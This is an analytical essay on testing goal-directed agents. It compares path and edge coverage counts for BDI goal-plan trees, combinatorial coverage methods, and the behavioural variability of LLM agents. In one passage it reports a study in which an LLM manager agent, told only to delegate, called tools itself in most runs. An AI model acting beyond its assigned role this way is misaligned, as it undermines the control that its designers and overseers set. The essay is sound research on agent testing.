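The equations don't fully determine how many tests succeed and how many fail, and the total is smallest when the split lets later parts reuse the most tests. *Minimum Number of Test Paths for Prime Path and other Structural Coverage* (2018) solves this problem for any control-flow graph as a minimum flow. Each test sends one unit from the start of the graph to the end, every edge must carry at least one unit, and the smallest total flow is the minimum number of tests.

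The two columns for all edges differ because a goal can also fail when none of its remaining plans is applicable. Winikoff's longer workshop version of *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (2016) considers both relevant plans, whose conditions may be false, and applicable ones. Adding an edge to each goal for "no applicable plan" raises the count from 78 to 141 and reproduces the other three figures from 2017 exactly. Winikoff and Cranefield left this kind of failure out of their path counts, so 78 is the fairer number to compare with the 2.5 × 10¹³ paths. For the go-home tree, the extra edges raise the total from 16 to 25.

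### What makes the number grow

The 259-goal tree is nearly three times as large as the 91-goal tree but needs far fewer tests, because it has two plans per goal instead of three. Winikoff's graph contains a separate copy of a plan for each sequence of alternatives that may have failed before it. A goal with two plans has four copies (either plan first, and the other one after it), a goal with three has 15, and a goal with four has 64. The effect compounds with each layer of the tree, since every copy of a plan contains copies of its subgoals.

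Covering all edges takes relatively few tests for Winikoff's four trees in the table, but none of them has more than three plans per goal, and an agent with more ways of pursuing each goal can need many more tests. By his equations, including the edges for "no applicable plan", a tree with four plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers needs 384,225 tests. The same tree with three plans per goal needs 6,391. A computer running a thousand tests a second could finish the larger suite in under seven minutes, but somebody would first have to decide what the agent should do in each test.

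Failure handling increases the number of tests much less than the number of paths, which it multiplies by about 33 billion in the 21-goal tree. Winikoff (2017) found that disabling it did not significantly reduce the number of tests. This is because a failed action then ends the run, so each action needs its own test in which it fails. Without failure handling, the 21-goal tree needs 62 tests for the actions, 21 for goals with no applicable plan, and two for successful runs, or 85 in total, compared with 141 with failure handling. Winikoff's finding seems too strong for trees with more plans, since the same calculation for the 91-goal tree gives 469 tests, about a fourteenth of the 6,391 needed with failure handling.

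### Faults that depend on earlier events

Winikoff does not conclude that BDI agents are easy to test. He repeats the argument that an agent's history affects what its plans do, so the same edge may lead to different behaviour in another run.

For example, suppose the go-home agent has a fault in how it cancels tickets. It keeps a record of each purchase, and if it misses its train, it cancels its ticket by closing the oldest record. This usually works because there is only one. But a broken ticket machine leaves an unfinished record. If the agent then buys a ticket by phone and misses the train, it closes the unfinished record and leaves the phone ticket open. Later, on the bus, it finds the open train ticket, mistakes the train's destination for its own and gets off at the wrong stop.

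Action d therefore misbehaves only after e has failed, f has succeeded and b has failed, in that order. Every path that exposes the fault begins with a e✗ f b✗ c. The agent can then pay its fare in four ways (g, h, g✗ h or h✗ g), and the bus ride that follows can succeed or fail as an action, so eight of the 162 paths expose the fault.

A suite can take every edge and avoid all eight. These are the tests that start with the train:

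| Test | Train plan | Bus plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a e✗ f b | Not needed |
| 2 | a✗ | c✗ |
| 3 | a✗ | c g✗ h✗ |
| 4 | a e✗ f✗ | c h✗ g✗ |
| 5 | a f✗ e✗ | c g d |
| 6 | a e b✗ | c h d✗ |
| 7 | a f b✗ | c g✗ h d |
| 8 | a f✗ e b✗ | c h✗ g d |

Eight more tests start with the bus and mirror these. They cannot expose the fault, because the agent rides the bus before trying to buy a train ticket. In test 1 the machine fails and the agent buys its ticket by phone, but it then catches its train. In tests 6, 7 and 8 the agent misses the train and takes the bus, but it bought its ticket another way. The suite meets the criterion with the minimum of 16 tests, and all of them pass.

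The tester could also have chosen, by luck, a suite that exposes the fault. If test 1 were a f b and test 7 began a e✗ f b✗, the suite would still cover every edge with 16 tests, and test 7 would expose the fault. The criterion does not favor either suite.

Such a fault can be rare for a single agent and still matter when many copies are running. If each action fails 5% of the time, independently, and the agent is equally likely to try either option first, the fault occurs in about one run in 1,900. An agent that goes home once a day would encounter it about every five years, but a thousand copies would together encounter it every couple of days.

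Criteria stronger than all edges but weaker than all paths help only a little. Edge-pair coverage requires the suite to include every pair of consecutive edges. If the graph has a node for each attempted action, there is a separate node for "f, after e has failed", so some test must follow a successful f at that node with a failed b. That test could still end with c✗, before the agent reaches the bus. Requiring every sequence of four consecutive edges would guarantee that some test exposes this fault, since four edges lead from that node through b, c and g to d. A fault that depends on a longer history would need longer sequences.

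Prime-path coverage does not reduce the number of tests for these trees. A prime path visits no node twice, except that it may end where it began, and is not part of a longer path of the same kind. The criterion is useful for programs with loops, where it replaces infinitely many paths with a finite set. A goal-plan tree without recursion produces a graph without loops, so its prime paths are its complete paths, and the go-home agent still needs 162 tests.

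### Criteria designed for BDI agents

Researchers have also defined criteria in terms of plans, events and messages, which are easier for an agent's programmer to recognise than the edges of a graph. Low, Chen and Rönnquist proposed an early set in 1999. *An Approach to Model Based Testing of Multiagent Systems* (Ur Rehman and Nadeem, 2015) describes the two kinds of graph that these criteria use. In one, nodes are plans and arcs are the messages or other events that start them. In the other, nodes are statements inside a plan, as in an ordinary control-flow graph. The criteria require a test suite to cover the nodes, arcs or paths of these graphs, and some also take into account whether a statement or plan succeeds or fails.

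An order of strength follows from these definitions. In either graph, covering all paths subsumes covering all arcs, which subsumes covering all nodes. Making every plan both succeed and fail subsumes merely running every plan. For plans that end in an action, making every action succeed and fail is stronger still, because a failed action makes its plan fail and a successful last action completes it. The go-home tree shows how far apart the requirements are:

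| What the suite must do | Fewest tests | A suite that does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every plan | 1 | a f✗ e b✗ c g✗ h d |
| Make every plan succeed and fail | 2 | a f✗ e b✗ c g✗ h d; c h✗ g d✗ a e✗ f b |
| Make every action succeed and fail | 3 | a f✗ e b✗ c g✗ h d✗; a✗ c h✗ g d; c✗ a e✗ f b |
| Take every edge of Winikoff's graph | 16 | The eight tests above and their mirror images |
| Follow every path | 162 | All paths |

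None of the suites in the first four rows exposes the fault in the bus ride.

Winikoff's criterion requires 16 tests rather than three because his graph contains separate copies of the same plan. It distinguishes a bus plan that the agent tries first from one that it tries after the train plan has failed. A coverage tool that marks lines or branches in the source code would treat them as the same plan and could report full coverage after three tests. Two testers who both claim to have covered every branch of an agent may therefore have done very different amounts of testing.

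Failure handling makes the weakest criteria easier to satisfy. One run can visit all six plans in the go-home tree (the train and bus plans and the four for tickets and fares) because the agent tries another plan when one fails. Without failure handling, each run would include only one way of buying a ticket or paying a fare, so the tester would need four runs. Failure handling also produces trillions of paths, so a tester who reaches full plan coverage in fewer runs has seen a smaller share of what the agent can do.

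Plan coverage is still useful for finding gaps. Zhang, Thangarajah and Padgham (2007), in *Automated Unit Testing for Agent Systems*, point out that if an agent never uses one of the plans for an event, there is probably an error, such as a plan condition that never holds. An ordinary coverage tool might report such a plan only as a few unexecuted lines, without linking them to an event that the agent handles some other way. Ur Rehman and Nadeem describe a related framework by Zhang and others that treats each plan as a unit. It checks whether the right event triggers the plan, whether the plan's precondition is sound, whether plans trigger each other in a cycle, and how many plans are applicable to each event.

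Other criteria concern the interactions between agents. Miller and colleagues turn a protocol (the permitted order of messages in a conversation) into a graph and define two sets of criteria on it. One set uses only the protocol, while the other also includes the plans that send and receive the messages. Ur Rehman and Nadeem extend this work by adding actions and percepts (pieces of information that an agent receives from its environment). Message coverage requires each message in the protocol to appear in at least one test path, and action coverage and percept coverage require the same for each action and percept. One of Ur Rehman and Nadeem's examples, a protocol for retrieving airport weather data, contains a loop and an optional part.

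These are node criteria, so they have the same weakness as the first rows in the table. A suite can include every message without including every order or combination. The method of generating tests also limits them to small graphs. Ur Rehman and Nadeem's algorithm finds all paths through the protocol graph, sorts them by length, and keeps those that satisfy the chosen criterion. This may be practical for a short conversation, but the algorithm could not finish finding all the paths through the 21-goal tree.

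### Covering combinations of factors

If a fault depends on a combination of events, a tester can make combinations the thing to cover. In t-way coverage, the tester lists the factors that might affect the program and the values each can take, then requires every combination of values of any t factors to appear in some test. With t = 2, every pair of values must appear. A covering array is a table of tests that achieves this, with one row per test and one column per factor. For three conditions that affect the go-home agent, four tests cover all pairs:

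| Test | Trains running | Dry weather | Buses running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. This array leaves out four of them, including the one where no trains or buses are running and it is raining, so even an agent with a bicycle has no way home. A tester would need t = 3 to be sure of including that case.

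The case for t-way coverage rests on evidence that most faults involve few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, a single factor triggered 29% to 68% of failures, at most two factors triggered 70% to 97%, and at most three triggered 89% to 99%. No failure required more than six. If the same holds for agents, a tester could find nearly all faults by covering far fewer than all paths. However, the study did not include goal-directed agents, and its factors were mostly inputs and settings, not the results of a program's own earlier actions.

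Covering arrays grow very slowly as the number of factors rises. Suppose that the outcomes of the 62 actions in the 21-goal tree were independent factors, each with two values, success and failure. Ten tests would cover all pairs:

1. In one test, every action succeeds.
2. In the other nine, each action fails in exactly five tests, and no two actions fail in the same five.

Each of the 62 actions can fail in a different set of five tests out of nine, because there are 126 such sets. Any two actions both succeed in the all-success test. They both fail in at least one other test, because two sets of five out of nine must overlap. Since the two sets differ but are the same size, each action also fails in at least one test where the other succeeds. Nine tests in total would not be enough. Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, proved in 1973 that nine tests can cover the pairs of at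 most 56 two-valued factors.

Testing remains practical at higher values of t. If the expected number of combinations missing from a random suite is below one, some suite of that size must include them all, so that size is an upper limit on the number of tests needed. For 62 two-valued factors, 95 tests are enough to cover all combinations of three factors, and 1,403 are enough for all combinations of six, the largest number of factors that Kuhn and colleagues found to be involved in any failure.

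### Why action outcomes are not independent factors

These small numbers do not apply to an agent's actions, because the tester can choose the weather and the state of the trains separately, but an agent attempts an action only if earlier ones went a certain way. In the all-success test above, the agent performs just 13 of its 62 actions. The array also has to include a test in which the first action of each top-level plan fails, because those two failures are one of the pairs it must cover. In that test, the agent tries both plans, fails twice and stops. The table row for that test also assigns outcomes to the other 60 actions, which the agent never attempts.

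Some combinations can't occur. The go-home tree has eight actions and therefore 112 pairs of outcomes, of which fifteen are impossible. For example, a failed walk to the station can't be followed by a successful train ride, and the agent can't buy a ticket both by machine and by phone. Software for building covering arrays can usually exclude impossible combinations, but the tester has to identify them, and in an agent they depend on the whole tree.

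A tester could try to restore independence by deciding in advance what would happen if the agent attempted each action. The go-home tree then has 11 two-valued factors: eight possible outcomes, plus which of the train and bus plans comes first, which ticket plan comes first and which fare plan comes first. Every combination of these settings produces exactly one run. But a test exposes the fault in the bus ride only if the following are all true:

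- The agent tries the train first, and tries the machine before the phone.
- The walk to the station succeeds, the machine fails, the phone purchase succeeds and the train ride fails.
- The walk to the bus stop succeeds, and so does at least one way of paying.

To guarantee such a test, the tester has to fix eight factors. A suite could include every combination of seven and still miss the fault, because both ways of paying might fail whenever the other seven settings are right. Eight-way coverage of two-valued factors takes at least 2⁸ = 256 tests, whereas following every path takes only 162. The fault is simple to describe because it involves only three earlier events and the bus ride, but most of the eight factors are needed to get the agent into a position where those events can happen.

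T-way coverage can still be used for agents, but it works best on conditions that the tester sets before or during the run. An agent with ten yes-or-no conditions in its environment would need six tests to cover all pairs, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination. Those six tests could reveal a plan that fails whenever it is raining and the agent has no bicycle, but they would show much less about how the agent behaves after several failed plans.

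### Covering the order of events

Ordinary t-way coverage also ignores order. The agent might try the bus first, fail at d, then find the machine broken, buy a ticket by phone and miss the train. This run contains all the outcomes involved in the fault, but the agent behaves correctly because the bus ride came first.

Sequence covering arrays address this part of the problem. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) developed them in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* for systems in which events can arrive in different orders. Each test is an ordering of all the events. For any t events, each of their possible orders must appear in at least one test, though other events may come between them. For t = 2, an ordering and its reverse are enough for any number of events. For t = 3, at least six tests are needed, because three events have six possible orders. The earlier counting argument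 shows that 68 tests are enough for t = 3 with 62 events, which have roughly 3 × 10⁸⁵ possible orderings.

The method assumes that every event occurs once in each test and that the tester can put the events in any order. An agent's actions satisfy neither condition. The go-home agent cannot buy a ticket before it has walked to the station, and in many runs it never buys one. External events fit the method better. A tester can run all six orders of three events (the rain stops, the trains start running late, a bus strike begins) and check whether the agent chooses a suitable plan after each change. But the tester does not control how far the agent has got when each event occurs. If the agent is already on a train when the bus strike begins, that order of events counts as covered even though the strike had no effect on the run.

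## Checks against a real platform, an industrial application and ordinary programs

The path counts come from an abstract model of how a BDI agent runs, applied to invented trees. The model could be wrong, and real agents could have very different trees. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore ran two of their trees on a commercial platform and counted the paths in a system built for the carmaker Daimler. They also calculated how many paths an ordinary program of the same size could have, to see whether BDI agents have unusually many.

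### Running the trees in JACK

Winikoff and Cranefield wrote their two smallest trees in JACK. One is a goal with two one-action plans, like getting a ticket by machine or phone, and the other has the shape of the go-home tree. Both plans for each goal were always applicable, and JACK could try them in either order. Each action was a few lines of code that printed the action's letter and then continued or failed. An input number controlled which actions failed and which plans came first. A driver program went through all the inputs, so the runs covered every possible choice.

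JACK produced six paths for the smaller tree and 162 for the larger. These matched, action for action, the paths that a short Prolog program had listed by following the abstract model. Matching paths are better evidence than matching totals, because mistakes in a count can cancel out. JACK descends from PRS, an early BDI system, and Winikoff and Cranefield argue that the result should hold for other systems in that family, such as dMARS, UM-PRS and JAM.

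The test confirms the execution model, but only for plans that stay applicable. It doesn't cover conditions that change after a failure, which is where platforms differ. The driver program forced JACK to use every order of plans, so the result isn't evidence that an agent would use them all on its own. And since the trees were artificial, the test doesn't show whether real agents have trees like these.

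### The Daimler workflow

Winikoff and Cranefield had trouble finding a real tree because they needed a BDI application that was not a toy and whose design was public, and most reports on industrial systems leave out the design. They used a prototype for managing engineering changes at Daimler, described in *BDI-Agents for Agile Goal-Oriented Business Processes* (Burmeister, Arnold and colleagues, 2008). When someone proposes a change to a car, the agent guides the request through five stages: initiation, description, evaluation, decision and implementation. Each stage is a goal with further goals below it. The plans are all at the bottom of the tree, and conditions determine which of them the agent uses. For example, how the agent finds the person responsible for a request depends partly on whether the person who filed it has already taken that role.

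The text of the paper gives 60 goals of this kind, but the diagram shows 57, and Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths in the diagram. They assumed that each plan is a simple sequence of actions and tried three lengths:

| Actions per plan | Successes, no failure handling | Failures, no failure handling | Successes, failure handling | Failures, failure handling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
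| 1 | 294,912 | 812,651 | 9.66 × 10¹¹ | 6.27 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 294,912 | 1,625,302 | 6.28 × 10¹⁵ | 8.96 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 294,912 | 3,250,604 | 2.98 × 10²⁰ | 9.69 × 10²⁰ |

The first row is the closest match to the uniform trees, whose lowest plans also have one action each. With failure handling, it gives about 1.6 × 10¹² paths, which would take about 50 years to cover at a thousand tests a second. The Daimler tree has 57 goals, but it has only about a fifteenth as many paths as the uniform tree with 21 goals.

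The difference arises because few of the Daimler goals offer a choice. The published totals fit a tree in which 13 goals have two plans, two have three, one has four, and the other 41 have one. Multiplying the choices gives 2¹³ × 3² × 4 = 294,912. In a uniform tree every goal has alternatives, including the top one, so a failure low in the tree can set off retries at each level above it, whereas in the Daimler tree the agent can retry only at the bottom.

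Winikoff and Cranefield call their figures lower bounds because the real plans are more complicated than a sequence of actions. One that Burmeister and colleagues show has two branches inside it. The count also leaves out several other features of the prototype:

- It can run independent parts of the process in parallel.
- It can skip optional goals.
- It has ten "maintain goals", which trigger a plan whenever some condition stops holding, such as the process being on course to meet its deadline.

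The figures with failure handling could also be too high. Burmeister and colleagues explain that programmers write different plans for different situations, and they do not describe the agent trying a second plan after a failure. If only one plan for each goal fits any situation, and the situation does not change during the run, the agent has no second plan to try. The number of successful paths would then be 294,912 again, before allowing for the features the count leaves out. With one action per plan, the total would be about 1.1 million, which a computer could cover in under 20 minutes at the same speed. Finding out which figure is closer would require examining the conditions or running the system, but Winikoff and Cranefield had only the shape of the tree.

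The developers found the prototype hard to test. They tried it on ten scenarios and report that the effort grew noticeably with the size of the model and the number of scenarios. The difficulty Burmeister and colleagues describe was mainly in writing conditions that led to the right behaviour in every scenario. The model has about 100 variables describing the situation, and changing one could activate some goals and skip others across much of the process. Winikoff and Cranefield cite the growing effort as a sign that the large behaviour space caused problems in practice, but the path count includes no conditions, so the developers' difficulty supports it only indirectly.

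Burmeister and colleagues also moved their model from the Jadex agent platform to another, and found that it behaved differently because the two platforms interpreted maintain goals and conditions differently. These differences added to the testing effort, and they are a reason not to extend the JACK result to every BDI platform.

A single application is weak evidence, and this one was a prototype that covered a simplified version of the real process. Its tree is also unusual for a BDI program, in which plans and goals normally alternate at every level. Winikoff and Cranefield acknowledge that their analysis is "somewhat pessimistic", since real trees need not be deep or heavily branched. They call for data from a range of applications.

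Later work offers little of this. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns how agents explain their actions, describes a tree published by Broekens and colleagues. The tree has 22 nodes, 14 of them actions, and a maximum depth of four. It is closer in size to the go-home tree, which has eight actions, than to the smallest of the four uniform trees, which has 62. The paper's main experiment uses 1,000 randomly generated trees with similar dimensions. Nobody appears to have published a survey of the trees in working BDI systems, so it is unclear whether the Daimler tree is large or small for its kind.

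### The most paths an ordinary program can have

For ordinary programs, Winikoff and Cranefield again leave out loops. A program is then a single statement, two programs in sequence, or a choice between two programs. The number of paths, n, follows from three rules:

```
n(statement) = 1
n(P ; Q)     = n(P) × n(Q)
n(P or Q)    = n(P) + n(Q)
```

To get as many paths as possible from m statements, a programmer would divide them into blocks that run one after another and make each block a choice between its statements. A block of three statements then has three paths, and the total is the product of the block sizes. The best size for a block follows from a few comparisons:

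1. A block of five or more is too large. Splitting off two of its n statements as a separate block gives 2 × (n − 2) paths, which is more than n.
2. A block of four has the same number of paths as two blocks of two.
3. Six statements have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths as three blocks of two, but 3 × 3 = 9 as two blocks of three.

The program with the most paths therefore uses blocks of three as far as possible, which gives 3^(m/3) paths if m is a multiple of three. For 62 statements, it has 20 blocks of three and one of two, so the maximum is 2 × 3²⁰, or about 7 billion. Winikoff and Cranefield prove that no other arrangement, including nested choices, gives more paths.

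They compare this maximum with BDI programs that have the same number of actions:

| Statements or actions | Most paths in an ordinary program | Successful paths in the BDI program | Failed paths in the BDI program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 6.97 × 10⁹ | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| 363 | 5.39 × 10⁵⁷ | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 776 | 2.5 × 10¹²³ | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 627 | 5.23 × 10⁹⁹ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

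The BDI program has more paths in every row, but in most rows the maximum for ordinary programs is also far too large to test. These figures alone therefore don't answer the objection that covering all paths is an unreasonable criterion for any program. The averages are more helpful. Winikoff and Cranefield list all 8,448 programs with seven statements and find a mean of 4.4 paths and a maximum of 12, which 32 of the programs reach. With nine statements the mean is 5.95 and the maximum 27. They don't go beyond nine statements, but the same average for 62 statements is about 3,500 paths, which a tester could cover in seconds. This is an average over every possible arrangement of statements, and the programs people actually write may differ.

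The comparison with the maximum also depends on an agent being free to try its plans in any order. If the order is fixed, the BDI program with 62 actions has about 54.6 million paths, well below the ordinary maximum of 7 billion, and the other three BDI programs also fall below that maximum. They still have far more paths than an average ordinary program.

The comparison also depends on what "equal size" means. A BDI programmer writes each plan once, and the interpreter handles the retrying. To get the same behaviour from an ordinary program, a programmer would have to write out the retrying, and the program would then have the same paths. The comparison therefore shows that BDI programs have more behaviour per action, but not that rewriting an agent in an ordinary language would make it easier to test.

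### Adding exception handling

The comparison is somewhat unfair because actions in the BDI model can fail, while statements in these ordinary programs cannot. Many ordinary languages handle failure with exceptions. When a statement goes wrong, it "throws" an exception, and control jumps to code called a handler. In 2017, Winikoff added handlers to the model of ordinary programs. BDI programs still needed more tests to cover all paths, even when he allowed contrived programs with any number of handlers.

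The results under all edges are less clear. In this table, the figures for ordinary programs are again the largest possible:

| Statements or actions | Plans per goal (BDI) | BDI program | Ordinary, no handlers | Ordinary, 1% handlers | Ordinary, any number of handlers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 2 | 141 | 62 | 122 | 1,892 |
| 363 | 3 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 | 65,704 |
| 776 | 2 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 | 300,701 |
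| 627 | 3 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 | 196,252 |

Without exception handlers, an ordinary program never needs more tests than it has statements, and the BDI program needs more tests than the ordinary one in every row. With unlimited handlers, the ordinary program needs more in every row, but Winikoff calls the program that produces these figures pathological because it consists of single statements inside deeply nested handlers. For a realistic number of handlers, he used 1% of statements, rounded up, because studies of object-oriented programs had found that between 0.25% and 1% of statements are exception handlers.

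On that basis, the BDI program needs more tests than an ordinary program of the same size in three of the four rows. The exception is the BDI program with 776 actions, which needs 1,585 tests, while its ordinary counterpart can need 6,940. Winikoff concludes that BDI programs are "mostly harder to test".

All four 1% figures still fit a strange program, in which every handler is nested around a single enormous choice and any statement can throw an exception to any of the handlers around it. With 776 statements, the program has eight handlers, so each of the other 768 statements needs nine tests, one in which it works and one for each handler. That makes 6,912 tests, and exceptions thrown inside the handlers add 28. Few programmers would write such a program, so the row is weak evidence that ordinary programs of that size are harder to test than BDI agents.

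The finding that the BDI program needs more tests in three of the four rows also depends on how Winikoff counted the BDI tests. His lower 2016 figures leave out the edges for "no applicable plan". With those figures, the BDI program would need more tests than an ordinary program with 1% handlers in only two rows, and in the second of these the difference is small (4,767 to 4,362). In both sets of figures, the most consistent pattern is that BDI programs with three plans per goal need more tests than ordinary programs with a realistic number of handlers.

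### Measurements of existing code

All of these comparisons use abstract programs. Zanbar and Kaminka, in *Agents are More Complex than Other Software*, measured about 140 real agent and robot projects and nearly 400 other projects, such as audio, finance and mobile software. The agents were simulated football teams, automated negotiators and chess engines. They had a higher average cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one) per method (a single named routine) than the other software. This average was among the measures that best separated the two groups. The robots were harder to tell apart from ordinary software.

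This supports the idea that agents involve more branching than other programs, but it does not test the path counts. Zanbar and Kaminka chose projects in C, C++ and Java so that the programs would be comparable, which excluded specialised BDI languages. The measure counts explicit branches, which is how programmers write most choices in those three languages. In a BDI program, the interpreter makes many of the choices, so counting the decisions in each plan would miss them.

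## Whether the path-count argument holds for agents built on language models

Winikoff and Cranefield could count paths because programmers write a BDI agent's plans. An LLM agent has no such prewritten plans, so a tester has no values of *j*, *k* and *d* to put into the equations. The agent may still have too many execution paths to test, but how much that matters depends on facts about language models that were not relevant to the BDI analysis.

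### The assumptions of the BDI analysis

A go-home agent with three plans keeps those three until a programmer adds another, whereas a language model makes up its plan as it goes along. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calls the state space of such agents "effectively infinite" because they work in natural language. Some of the plans are unintended. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) built a toy calculator from three LLM agents, one to break expressions into steps, one to do the arithmetic with tools, and a manager told to delegate and never call a tool itself. They ran it 290 times on one formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. In most runs the manager called the arithmetic tools anyway. The calculating agent sometimes used a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none, because the model had put parentheses around parts of it. A goal-plan tree drawn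 from the specification would not contain either of these branches.

Standard BDI failure handling never tries the same plan twice for one goal, but an LLM agent may repeat a failed call many times or not at all. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made actions fail at random with 15% probability, so retrying was sensible. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to the failed action at some point in about 59% of cases, while GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, never repeated it immediately. Unlimited repeats would make the number of paths infinite, as they do for a BDI agent, but in practice the harness stops the run after some number of steps.

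The BDI model also gives an action two outcomes, success and failure, which is a low estimate for a tool call. A tool call returns text, and the right response depends on what the text contains. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) distinguish temporary faults (call again), faults in the request (correct it and call again), missing permissions (stop and tell the user) and ambiguous errors, which have no single right response. Some of the benchmarks they survey add silent corruption, in which the tool appears to work but returns wrong data.

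The tester also doesn't know the tree in advance. Fournier and colleagues reconstructed one from their logs with process mining, a technique that assembles recorded events into a graph. This graph contains only the branches that have already occurred, so a tester can't use it to calculate what share of all branches the tests have covered. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that there is no widely accepted standard for judging whether agent tests are adequate.

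The BDI analysis assumes that an agent's history affects what it does next, and this premise holds more strongly for LLM agents. A BDI agent's past affects its actions through its beliefs, the state of the world and the list of plans it has tried. A language model conditions each step on the whole text of the run so far, including details that no programmer thought relevant. Woo and colleagues gave models identical advice after a failed call, but varied where the advice appeared and whether the failed call stayed in the conversation. They tested 13 open models on software that always produces the same output for the same input, so chance could not explain the differences. When the advice replaced the failed call, Llama models made severe errors about when to stop. They avoided these errors when the call stayed in place and the advice followed in a new message.

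An LLM agent can take different paths on the same input, unlike the BDI programs that Winikoff and Cranefield ran in JACK. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The runs used three models and two harnesses, with ten repeats of each setting. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, even at temperature 0, which should make the model always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).

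In one example, the model Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens in two runs on an issue in the web framework Django, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In one of the runs, the model then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory and succeeded. Deterministic software like that of Woo and colleagues would let a tester repeat either run exactly, but not choose in advance which one to get.

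### A count of tool sequences

A crude count is still possible. If an agent has 10 tools and runs for 20 steps, and each call either succeeds or fails, then each step has 20 possibilities. That gives 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, sequences, without counting differences in how calls are worded. Covering them at a thousand tests a second would take more than three quadrillion years, compared with 780 years for the 21-goal BDI tree.

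The figure of 20²⁰ proves little by itself. A pocket calculator with 20 keys also allows 20²⁰ sequences of 20 key presses, but that does not make calculators untestable. The BDI count excludes sequences that the program cannot produce, such as riding the train before walking to the station, whereas the figure of 20²⁰ includes every sequence, even one in which the agent checks the weather 20 times after a user asks it to book a meeting.

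The count also depends almost entirely on the length of the run. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs by coding agents in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. On the same 110 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions with a generic harness, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 54.4 with the Claude Code harness at a very high reasoning setting. The formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences for 13 steps and 2 × 10⁷⁰ for 54. The ratio between these counts is not a sensible measure of how much harder the second agent is to test.

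Errors make runs longer for LLM agents, as they do for BDI agents. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that models were more likely to call a tool after a failed call than after a successful one, and that runs lasted longer after a first failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful runs by command-line coding agents had recovered from at least one error. A test suite of only error-free paths would therefore leave out most of the ways these agents succeed.

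Longer runs are not always more varied, because a weak language model may repeat the same steps. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), which tests the use of scientific tools, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task and got 23.4% right, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that in 48.6% of failed runs the agent kept calling tools intensively after an error without recovering. Many of the extra sequences that retries create therefore repeat the same mistake, and a tester may learn little from them.

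A strict limit on steps would reduce the number of paths, but it would probably also cut off some runs that would have succeeded. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents on 416 tasks that some of them solved and others did not. On the same task, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed. Failed runs look longer when researchers pool easy and hard tasks.

### Whether a few paths account for most runs

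If an agent nearly always follows one of three or four paths, a tester who covers those has covered most of what users will see, however many other paths are possible. Some measurements suggest that agents do keep to a few paths. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 short tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The agents had ten tools, as in the count above. Depending on the model, they averaged only 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences per task over the ten runs.

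Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found somewhat more variety on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents had three tools, and each model answered each question ten times. Mehta also ran the four models five times each on 50 coding tasks:

| Model | Correct answers | Distinct action sequences in 10 runs | Mean steps per question | Mean steps per coding task | Variation in length of coding runs |
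| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 5.1 | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 5.4 | 81.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 4.7 | 27.9 | 68.9% |

The last column is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. Mehta does not report how many of the coding runs followed the same sequence, but runs of different lengths cannot have done so. The small numbers of distinct sequences come from tasks of about two to five steps, and do not indicate how many to expect from a coding agent that takes 50. Among the questions, those with longer runs had more distinct sequences for all four models.

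Long runs may still be similar in coarser ways. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compared five independent attempts at each software issue in a set. The attempts changed many of the same files, even when all five failed, and later attempts added less and less. A few runs may therefore be enough to find an agent's usual approach to a task, but further runs are an inefficient way to find unusual ones.

Developers can also reduce the variety of sequences by lowering the temperature. On a subset of 20 questions with five runs each, Mehta found that Claude and Gemini followed a single sequence per question at temperature 0, with almost no change in accuracy. Llama still averaged 2.3 sequences per question. Performance can drop much more on other tasks. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at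 temperature 0.

All these studies repeat a fixed request. Users make different requests, and each may have its own usual path, so an agent with two paths per task can have a great many in total. Vague requests also increase the variety of paths. Yagubyan's agents averaged 2.4 sequences on deliberately ambiguous tasks and 1.6 on scheduling.

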